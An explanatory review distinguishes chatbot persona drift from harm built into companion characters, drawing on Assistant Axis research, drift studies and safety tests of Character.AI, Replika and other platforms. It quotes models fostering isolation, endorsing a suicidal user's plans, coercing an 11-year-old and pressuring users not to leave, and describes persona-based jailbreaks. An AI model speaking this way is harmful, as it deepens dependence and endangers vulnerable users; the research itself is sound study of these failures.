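# Assistant persona breakdown and harm from designed companion characters in AI incident records

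## What do persona breakdown and persona-design harm mean?

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to the user, including its name, manner, values and stated relationship to the user. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many kinds of task under one default helpful persona. A companion chatbot, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, exists mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Either kind can cause harm in two very different ways: by departing from the character its designer intended, or by keeping to that character when the character itself is harmful.

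*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, left its assistant character. The researchers simulated a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen first offered to listen, as an assistant might. Then the user began to withdraw from other people, and Qwen went along with it. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and promised never to ask the user to change that. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide during the conversation.

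The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why* (2025), a reprint of a Washington Post story, gives a contrasting example from a real child's phone. An 11-year-old, "R", chatted on Character.AI with a character titled "Mafia Husband". When she objected to a sexual scene, it replied "I don't care what you want" and told her she had no choice. The reply seems to be in character rather than a slip, since the name suggests a domineering gangster.

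However, the article does not reproduce the text behind the character, so it is an inference, though a fair one, that somebody wrote the coercion in. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) studied 2.1 million greetings that users had written for characters on the site. Mafia romance was among the fifteen most-used themes, and the boyfriends and husbands in the greetings ranged from supportive to abusive. IBTimes UK's *Parents File Lawsuit Against Character.AI* quotes the description of one character listed on the site's homepage, "Step Dad", as an "aggressive, abusive, ex-military, mafia leader".

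Persona breakdown is conduct in which a chatbot departs from its intended character, as Qwen did when it made its promise. Because Qwen's departure was gradual, it is also persona drift, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes as movement away from the personality the provider specified. Persona-design harm is harm from conduct that fits the intended character, so the design is at issue. R's case is an example if "Mafia Husband" was written the way its name suggests.

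### How a persona is made

Developers pre-train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. A model that can predict what a character will say next can play that character, so pre-training gives the model a great many personas. Post-training then teaches it to play one by default, the helpful AI assistant. Developers do this with curated example conversations, rewards based on human ratings, and training against a written specification.

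The assistant seems to be assembled from characters that existed in the model before post-training. Lu and colleagues isolated a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates the default assistant from the average of several hundred other roles. They then shifted the activations of two models that had not yet gone through post-training along that direction, and had the models continue the phrase "My job is to". The continuations moved towards supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant. The other characters remain after post-training. Lu and colleagues think drift is possible because post-training ties the model only loosely to the assistant.

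Ko and Geiping relay a more radical view from the blogger nostalgebraist, that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character which the model fills in with patterns from its training. If that is right, the definitions above are hard to apply wherever the designer left the character's behavior unspecified, because there is no intended character for the conduct to depart from or fit.

A system prompt, which is text that a company places ahead of the conversation, can give a model another persona or adjust its default one. The model often adopts the new persona only partly. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. OpenAI adjusted a default persona in January 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to an entry in its *Model Release Notes* headed "Personality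 System Prompt Update".

On a companion site, the character definition is the text that selects the persona. Character.AI gives character creators four main fields: a short description, used as a subtitle; a greeting, which opens the chat and primes the model; a long description of up to 500 letters; and a free-form field of up to 32,000, which the site calls the definition. Most creators write far less than these limits allow. Lee and Joseph found long descriptions on 33% of characters and the free-form field on only 4%, though their crawler could count only what the pages showed. A typical character has a name, a subtitle and an opening scene, and the model fills in the rest based on the type of character. "Mafia Husband" may have needed very little writing to behave as it did.

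### Whose intention counts

Up to four parties can shape a persona. A laboratory trains the model and gives it a default persona. A company deploys the model and writes the system prompt; OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT. On Character.AI, the company creates some characters, and users can write others and publish them for strangers. The user in the chat can override much of this. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and Qwen adopted the role.

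The intended character is the persona that the responsible designer meant the chatbot to show, as far as the evidence reveals it. The four parties can want different things, so we identify the responsible designer by asking who set the trait in dispute. Some characters sent R graphic descriptions of non-consensual sex, and the app attached a notice that the AI sometimes generates a reply that "doesn't meet our guidelines". Such a reply may be exactly what the character's author intended and still break the company's rules. If the author of "Mafia Husband" made him coercive, the author's text defines the character, and the company's guidelines are an outside limit on it. The company is still accountable for choosing to host the character and letting a child reach it, which are also design decisions.

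### Where the intended character is written down

For a general assistant, the best public evidence of intended behaviour is a behaviour specification. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI publishes its specification partly because a clear target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Nearly the same question separates persona breakdown from persona-design harm.

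OpenAI has been fairly explicit about companionship. An essay from inside the company, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, gives the goal for ChatGPT's default personality as "warm, thoughtful, and helpful without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even where the user sees it as a kind of companion. If ChatGPT had made Qwen's promise after that date, the promise would clearly have been out of character. The case is a little weaker for Qwen, because Lu and colleagues compared the model with its own default behaviour, sampled under neutral instructions, rather than with a document from Alibaba.

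A specification states a developer's aim, which may differ from how its models behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it. Breakdown therefore includes both drift and cases where a model learned the wrong manner in training and departs from its intended character in its first reply. OpenAI revised the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August and October 2026, and when it finds a mismatch it may correct either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Anyone judging an old incident therefore needs the version in force at the time.

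The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around underlying values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that it drops most of the style rules and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Spec similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The loss of the style rules matters more here than the new headings, because manner is part of a persona and there is now less public text to compare a change of manner against.

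Evidence of how a product is meant to behave is less complete for companion products. A character's greeting and description, when public, are the closest thing to a specification. Marketing can also help show what the company intended. Lee and Joseph quote Replika's website, which presents the product as "always ready to chat when you need an empathetic friend", so the company could hardly call constant availability a malfunction.

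Much of the rest is private. OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out parts of its training and some internal policy distinctions. It also says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. The release note on GPT-5.2's personality describes the intended effect of the new system prompt without printing the prompt. Companion sites hold private characters that no outside researcher has sampled. Because intended character can be recorded only "so far as evidence reveals it", the entry for some incidents will have to be "unknown".

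### Persona and guardrail

News coverage of chatbot harm tends to conflate three events: a chatbot leaves its persona, stays in a harmful one, or fails to apply a guardrail. A guardrail is a limit meant to hold whatever character the chatbot plays, such as a crisis response or an age check.

OpenAI's Spec has a version of this division. Developers and users can change its defaults but not its hard rules, which apply in every conversation. In OpenAI's examples, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is a default, but it should refuse to help a user make a bomb. Most of what people would call ChatGPT's personality falls under the defaults. The limits on role-play with teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025 work as guardrails. The model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17, whatever persona it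 has been given.

People understandably treat persona breakdown and guardrail failure as one failure, because the two can happen together. OpenAI put "Respect real-world ties" at the root level, which no instruction can override, so a ChatGPT that promised a lonely user exclusive companionship would both leave its persona and miss a guardrail. In the Qwen conversation, the model slid into devotion and missed the allusion to suicide at the same time.

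R's chats show that persona-design harm can occur without persona breakdown. She was 11, although Character.AI's terms required users to be at least 13. One character, "School Bully", described several boys assaulting her. When she told it that she had attempted suicide, it asked, "You've attempted … what?" and she answered that she had tried to kill herself. The article mentions no crisis message or other intervention at that point. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the character broke persona, so a model that was better at staying in character would not have helped her.

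Leaving the assistant persona does not always cause harm either. It makes worse characters possible but does not determine which one the user will meet. Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant in Qwen's activations, but a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

### Why the label matters to incident trackers

An incident tracker is a public collection of reported AI harms. The AI Incident Database (AIID) files press reports under numbered incidents. Its entry for R's case, *Incident 1498* (2026), lists the "Mafia Husband" chatbot among the systems involved. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects and classifies incidents automatically from news sources. Researchers, regulators and developers can use such collections to see what goes wrong and how often, but they depend on the labels to do this.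 The failure mechanism is the field or label in a record that describes how the harm came about.

If an incident record gives the wrong mechanism or none, its users can choose the wrong remedy. If a chatbot drifted from its assistant persona, whoever trains the model needs to fix it, and testers should run long, emotional conversations to find similar failures. If the chatbot behaved as written, whoever wrote, approved or hosted the character needs to fix it. Steadier role-play could then make matters worse, since a more consistent "Mafia Husband" would be more consistently coercive. A single tally of "chatbot harms" would combine the two problems, so it could fall because assistants had become more stable even if companion characters were still hurting children at the same rate.

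## How does a general assistant leave its intended character?

In the transcript, Qwen gradually shifts from listener to sole companion. The transcript does not show what happened inside the model, or whether it was still in its assistant persona when it made its promise. Lu and colleagues isolated a direction in models' activations, which they call the Assistant Axis, that offers a way to measure this. Much of the later research on drift refers to it.

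### Measuring distance from the assistant

The researchers used three open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Pairing each prompt with each question gave 1,200 responses per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 responses from each model behaving as itself. A judge model rated how fully each response played its role, and the researchers dropped roles that a model rarely took on.

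At each layer of the network, a model's activations form a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Lu and colleagues averaged the lists from a middle layer over all the tokens in a role's responses. The resulting role vector can be pictured as the position of "ghost" or "consultant" in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bard, ghost and leviathan, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The order of roles along it was nearly the same in all three models. The default assistant was almost at the evaluator end of this component, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. So the biggest difference between personas in these models seems to be how closely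 they resemble the assistant.

The axis itself comes from a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The second average uses only responses that fully played the role. The axis points from the average character towards the assistant. Projecting a response onto the axis measures how far the response's activations lie in that direction, as a single number. A higher number means the response is closer to the default assistant and further from the other characters. A low number doesn't identify which character the model has taken up.

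The axis has some influence over which character a model plays, rather than only tracking differences in vocabulary, such as those between ghosts and consultants. The researchers tested this by shifting the three models' activations along the axis, a technique called steering. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to be an economist, it stopped mentioning Alibaba and said it was born in São Paulo. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's limits) that assign a villainous persona.

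### Which conversations move a model

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues had other models play human users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They repeated this with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one model's quirks skewed the results. The assistants had no system prompt, so they had not been instructed to play another character.

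In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed in the assistant's usual range, although Gemma drifted out of it a little on writing tasks, probably because some users wanted a particular literary voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved much further from the assistant persona, whichever model played the user.

The researchers next tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the content of the user message just before it. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Bounded tasks, technical questions and practical how-to's kept the models near the assistant. Messages that disclosed emotions or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature moved them away.

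These figures suggest that a model drifts mostly in response to what the user has just said, rather than because the conversation has grown longer, and that the drift is gradual because the user's messages change gradually. The user's influence is hard to separate completely from the model's, since each user message is partly a reaction to the model's earlier replies. The drift can also reverse. While playing the insider-trading broker, Qwen answered unethical requests every time. A run of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back into the assistant's range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

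### From distance to harm

To test whether a model is more dangerous when it is far from the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues combined their 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges at varying distances from that persona. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The model gave harmful answers more often the further its opening reply was from the assistant persona, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When the opening reply was close to the persona, the model very rarely gave a harmful answer.

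The correlations are moderate. Squaring them gives 15% to 27%, so most of the variation in harmful answers came from something other than distance. The choice of role is an obvious candidate, as the angel and the demon showed. The experiment also moved the models by assigning them roles, so it did not measure how often a model gives harmful answers after drifting in an emotional conversation, for which the study offers only case studies.

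In the Qwen conversation, the projection fell gradually as the replies changed. Early on, Qwen described itself as "someone who will always listen without judgment". When the user talked about going off-grid, it answered "I will walk with you there", and then promised exclusive companionship.

In Llama's conversation, which ended worse, a simulated user in distress became attached to the model. Llama was cautious at first and described its main goal as providing assistance. Later it claimed a special relationship, telling the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". The user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and then that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama did not recognise an emergency and endorsed this, telling them, "You're leaving behind the pain, the suffering, and the heartache".

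In a third conversation, a user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had by then moved far from its assistant persona, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

The researchers staged these conversations, with a person or a model behaving in ways that might lead to trouble. The conversations show that a general assistant can become a sole companion without anyone asking it to play one, but they don't show how often this happens to real users.

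### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a set value. At each chosen layer it replaces the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. An activation of (1, 5) has a projection of 1. The minimum of 1 − 3 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2 along the axis and the activation becomes (3, 5). The second number, which is unrelated to the axis, stays the same. An activation of (4, 5) is already above τ, so it does not change.

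The researchers tried many thresholds and groups of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best setting put τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in the recorded responses and capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This setting cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The 60% figure refers to persona-based jailbreaks, in which someone is trying to make the model misbehave. It comes from the best setting found in a search that used the same kind of test, so it may slightly overstate how well the method works. There is much less evidence on lonely or suicidal users. The researchers replayed the case studies with capping on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen still offered support but pointed the user towards other people, and Llama identified the suicidal thoughts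 as signs of serious distress. Only someone with access to a model's internals can apply the method, and the researchers consider its use in a live product an open problem.

### Do newer commercial assistants drift?

Lu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Models played most of the users. None of the three assistants was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers switched off in Qwen. They also think some of the assistant's character probably does not lie along any single straight line in activation space. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction to study role-play, but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) extracts the axis from newer open models, including Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4, but uses it to study deference to sources rather than drift.

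Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they have to study behaviour. The closest follow-up to the companion conversations is *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight assistants that anyone could use for free in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a computer-science student and a recently widowed retiree. Each user opened with an ordinary request and then, over up to 12 turns, treated the chatbot more and more as a person, as a loved one, or as a substitute for other people. Some conversations combined all three kinds of pressure, and a control group had none.

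Two judge models scored every reply in 800 conversations from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). The table gives the main judge's results. The middle column shows the average over all conversations, and the last column shows how fast the model's acceptance of affectionate language and its own emotional overtures grew under combined pressure.

| Assistant | Average score (0–3) | Change per turn under combined pressure |
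|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.99 | +0.23 |

An increase of 0.3 per turn is roughly a full grade every three turns. By its tenth reply, Gemini 3 Flash was telling a widower "you are never 'gone' from my perspective". Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who was relying on it for decisions, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

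Models from the same company resembled each other much more than models of similar size from different companies did, so Singh and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the differences. If they are right, companies can address the problem by changing their post-training.

The ranking of the eight assistants is more reliable than their scores. The Claude models did best, but the main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users. The second judge, GPT-5.2, produced almost the same ranking, which makes bias towards Claude models a less likely explanation. However, the highest average was only 2.4 times the lowest in GPT-5.2's scores, compared with 7.1 times in the main judge's. Combined pressure also had a significant effect on only four models by GPT-5.2's scores, compared with six by the main judge's.

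The benchmark applies the same standard to every model, whatever its maker intended. OpenAI's rules on users' real-world ties define what is out of character for ChatGPT, but judging Grok would require knowing how xAI wants it to treat a user who is becoming dependent. Timing can help separate drift from a manner learned in training. Drift is more likely if the model grows warmer as the user does, while warmth from the first reply suggests training, as with the 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable.

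Coding barely moved the models in the original experiment, but it is less safe in long sessions. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some thousands of steps long. They copied the conversation at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared the answer with the one the same model gave after an equal length of meaningless filler. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after hours of debugging.

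When tested on one long session, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations moved at least 0.3 points away from the assistant's usual manner on a scale of 0 to 3. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 moved by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by almost nothing, so newer models are not always steadier. Across all sessions, the shift was usually present at the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. This fits the earlier finding that a conversation's content matters more than its length.

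This is weak evidence of persona breakdown, though. The size of the shift depended heavily on the judge, and when Claude Sonnet 5 was the model under test, five judges disagreed on the direction of the shift. Ding and colleagues also count a cautious answer with no personal preferences as the assistant's proper manner, but a developer might be happy for its coding assistant to have a favourite language.

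Ding and colleagues' test of the Assistant Axis is more troubling for the original study. After a coding session, they steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis. The projection recovered as expected, but the answers did not, and the judge's score fell slightly as the steering got stronger. They changed only one layer and looked at manner rather than harmful answers, so the result does not refute activation capping, but it suggests that a model's projection can return to the assistant's range while its answers still don't sound like the assistant.

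### Personas set by a prompt fade too

Research on drift began with personas assigned by a system prompt, where models often drift toward the general assistant character rather than away from it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of instructed chatbots talk to each other, using models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. The chatbots departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the initial prompt as the conversation grows.

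Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, extended such conversations to more than 100 rounds. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The characters faded over time as the models' answers became more like those they gave with no persona. This happened faster when the user wanted help with tasks than when the user asked the character about itself. At the start, the models in character complied with harmful requests more often than the plain assistant did, but they refused more of these requests as the characters faded.

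*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) follows three models over 100 turns and reports that their sarcastic personas became less hostile, while their cold ones became warmer and more human-like. Each persona moved towards its own model's default style. A company that prompts a model to be impersonal, perhaps to discourage attachment, could therefore find that it becomes warmer in long conversations.

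The state a model settles into depends on the model and on who is talking to it. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics in 20-turn conversations and compared the text of their replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved into a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call such regions attractors. They recount a well-known example from Anthropic's own tests, the "spiritual bliss" state. More than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude into symbols.

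When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's region. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way on average, and Claude Haiku about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. No humans took part, so this is only indirect evidence about an assistant with a lonely user. Still, the unequal movement fits the differences between companies that Singh and colleagues found, with some models giving way to the other side of a conversation much more easily than others.

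Personas still fade in 2026 models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 to play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full persona prompt during the conversation reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method used a second model to monitor the conversation and write a specific correction when the student's symptoms became too weak or too strong. This reduced drift by 87%, but no method eliminated it.

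In a companion product, the same fading would turn a written character back into something like a general assistant. The user might well feel this as a loss, but if the character was abusive, the results from Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the conversation could become safer.

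## How do companion products build characters, and how risky are they?

A persona that exists only in a prompt tends to fade, but companies that sell companions can also tune the model, store what the user has told it, and build an app around the character. Many earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. It also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, of whom 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

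### Character platforms and single-companion apps

On a character platform, users write characters and publish them for strangers to talk to. Character.AI and JanitorAI each draw more than 100 million visits a month, according to *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025). A single-companion app gives each user one character to keep. Replika, the best-known example, begins with a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health. It then shows the companion as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate.

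Many products fall in between. Nomi starts new users with one companion and sells them more by subscription. Paradot has users create a character and then shows them characters that other people made. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from the app's name whether the company, the user or someone else set the trait that caused trouble.

### The layers of a companion

Wei and colleagues say that platforms often start with an existing model and fine-tune it (train it further) to stay in character and speak more freely, including about sex. Fine-tuning can weaken the original developer's guardrails, even in areas the platform didn't mean to change. Some platforms also let users choose the model and adjust its settings, so two people talking to the same character may get quite different behaviour.

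Companion products build a character by adding a written definition to a model. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the text behind 5.76 million Character.AI characters for *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). The site requires only a name and a greeting to create a character, and it screens creators' text with a basic keyword filter. The researchers still found a character described as a "pedophile", and the site had not removed it several months after they reported it.

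Kieserman and colleagues then read 2,468 of the definitions closely, 1,468 from the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random. Many set up an intimate role-play in which a young, masculine character has power over the user, and a substantial number of the intimate role-plays involved violence or unequal power. In Reddit posts about the site, some users complained that characters pushed sex or violence too far, while many complained that they didn't go far enough. A definition, like a developer's specification, shows only how a character is meant to behave.

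The opening scene comes next, and on some platforms part of what follows is scripted too. Wei and colleagues found characters whose first reply was fixed, whatever the user had written.

Memory makes the character seem continuous. Replika keeps a "diary" for the companion, which Rauh and colleagues think strengthens the illusion that the companion is active while the app is closed. On character platforms, memory depends largely on the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Many platforms charge for a larger window.

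A paywall can change a companion's persona. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* that Replika at first offered erotic role-play only to adults who paid for its premium version. Free users and subscribers were therefore supposed to get different companions.

The last layer is the app around the chat. Linky sets daily tasks and has slot-machine games. HiWaifu plays a full-screen advert whenever a user opens a chat and suggests similar characters whenever the user closes one. Rauh and colleagues followed a script to walk through five apps and recorded 87 cases in which an app misled users, or hid or delayed information they needed. A record based only on the chat transcript can miss this part of the design.

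### Unsafe answers on sixteen platforms

Wei and colleagues ran the largest safety test of character platforms so far. They chose 16 popular platforms and left out Replika because it centres on a single private companion. From each platform they selected 100 of the most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing.

The test used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark with 16 categories, including hate, fraud, manipulation and illegal activity. The researchers split the questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave each popular character one list. They then reshuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters, so each platform's characters received every question twice.

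The researchers asked each question in a new chat. They asked it twice in a row, because some first replies were preset or cut short, and joined the two answers. An automatic judge scored the result from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as unsafe. The judge's ratings matched the researchers' own labels on 85% of a set of 500 answers. Adult content did not count against characters that were allowed to produce it.

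The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, with rates from 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland. Ten general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7%, and none reached 25%.

General models almost never gave unsafe answers to questions that invited discrimination or false beliefs, but the typical companion platform did so about 60% of the time. Adult filters were also unreliable, as characters that were not supposed to produce adult content failed on 46% of the questions in that category.

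Scores for characters on the same platform differed by more than chance would explain. Popular characters scored worse than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on 8 of those 13. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. Another possible explanation is that users like villainous characters.

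To compare characters across platforms, the researchers subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores. Four occupations scored more than 0.15 above average: villain, sex worker, adult content creator and member of a criminal group, a category that would include "Mafia Husband". Cruel, vain and corrupt characters scored about 0.13 above average, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones scored about 0.10 below.

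### How much is due to the platform?

The platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time and the general models 17.7%, a gap of 47.4 percentage points. The worst occupations add only a little over 15 points. On an average platform, a villain would therefore give unsafe answers about 80% of the time and a humble character about 55%, which is still roughly three times the rate of a general model. This suggests that a platform's choice of model, tuning and filters matters more than what any one author writes.

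However, Wei and colleagues did not test the same model with and without a character. The general models answered as themselves, while the platforms' models were all playing characters. Role-play alone can make a model less safe, as Lu and colleagues found when they assigned roles to ordinary open models. If playing any character accounted for 30 of the 47 points, only 17 would be left for tuning and filters, about as much as the villain's occupation adds. A fair test would ask one platform's model the same questions with no character, with a mild one and with a cruel one.

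The 15 points are also an average over many villains by many authors. One carefully written character could be much worse.

The scores come from single questions in new chats, so they cannot show how a character behaves after weeks of intimacy. The questions mostly concern crime, hate and deception, not dependence or isolation. Joining two answers also gives a character a second chance to write something unsafe, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

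Wei and colleagues point out that fiction needs bad characters, and they are not trying to eliminate every unsafe conversation. They score a villain's threat the same way as a villain's workable plan for fraud. The threat may be what the character's author and the user wanted, but the plan is dangerous outside the story, so a guardrail should address it. The researchers are likewise more troubled by criminal characters that give real criminal advice than by characters that are merely unpleasant.

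Public descriptions help predict which characters will be unsafe. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. It reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means it caught every unsafe character and raised no false alarms. Its task was easier than a real moderator's because the researchers left out characters that were only slightly worse than average.

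### What Replika users shared

Zhang and colleagues studied Replika using screenshots of conversations that users posted to the Reddit forum r/replika from March 2017 to March 2023. Extracting the text gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers developed the categories on a sample of 2,000 excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the rest.

Using GPT-4o, the researchers marked 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) as containing harmful behaviour by Replika. They had found harm in only 454 (22.7%) of the 2,000 excerpts they read themselves, so GPT-4o probably labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than they did. The table breaks down the harmful instances.

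| Category | Share of harmful instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Persisting with sexual advances after a refusal |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user's daughter was bullied |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Telling a user "You're a failure" |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Treating a suicide plan as a treat for tomorrow |
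| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it had used a hidden camera |

Relational transgression means breaking the rules people expect in a close relationship. It includes disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Some users were hurt when Replika told them it had been with somebody else.

These percentages do not measure how often Replika harms people. Calculating that rate would require a count of all conversations, but the study includes only those that users chose to post. Someone might have a thousand dull exchanges with Replika and share the one that shocked them. Other users may have been too ashamed or upset to post anything, so the sample could miss serious cases. Some posters were trying to provoke the chatbot. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika virtual weapons to see what it would do. A screenshot may also leave out what the user said first.

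Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's role in harmful behaviour. They call it a perpetrator when it starts the behaviour and carries it out, and an instigator when it starts the behaviour by encouraging the user. If the user starts the behaviour, Replika is a facilitator when it joins in or helps, and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. For example, Replika was an enabler when it replied "LETS DO IT!!!" to a user who talked about jumping off a tall building.

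The roles help show what kind of safeguard was missing, but they don't separate persona breakdown from persona-design harm. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a perpetrator whether its designer meant it to be supportive or wrote it as a bully. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Replika was meant to be friendly and supportive and "diverged" from this. That explanation fits the insults well, but it fits less well when a companion asks for a necklace from the in-app shop after the user has said they can't afford one, because the company profits from the request.

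### What happens when a user says goodbye

Researchers who start the conversations themselves can calculate a rate because they can count every conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used this approach to study the moment when a user tries to leave. They first looked at three sets of real chats and found that people said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

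They then tested six apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. Two people checked each reply for emotional pressure to stay, and found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

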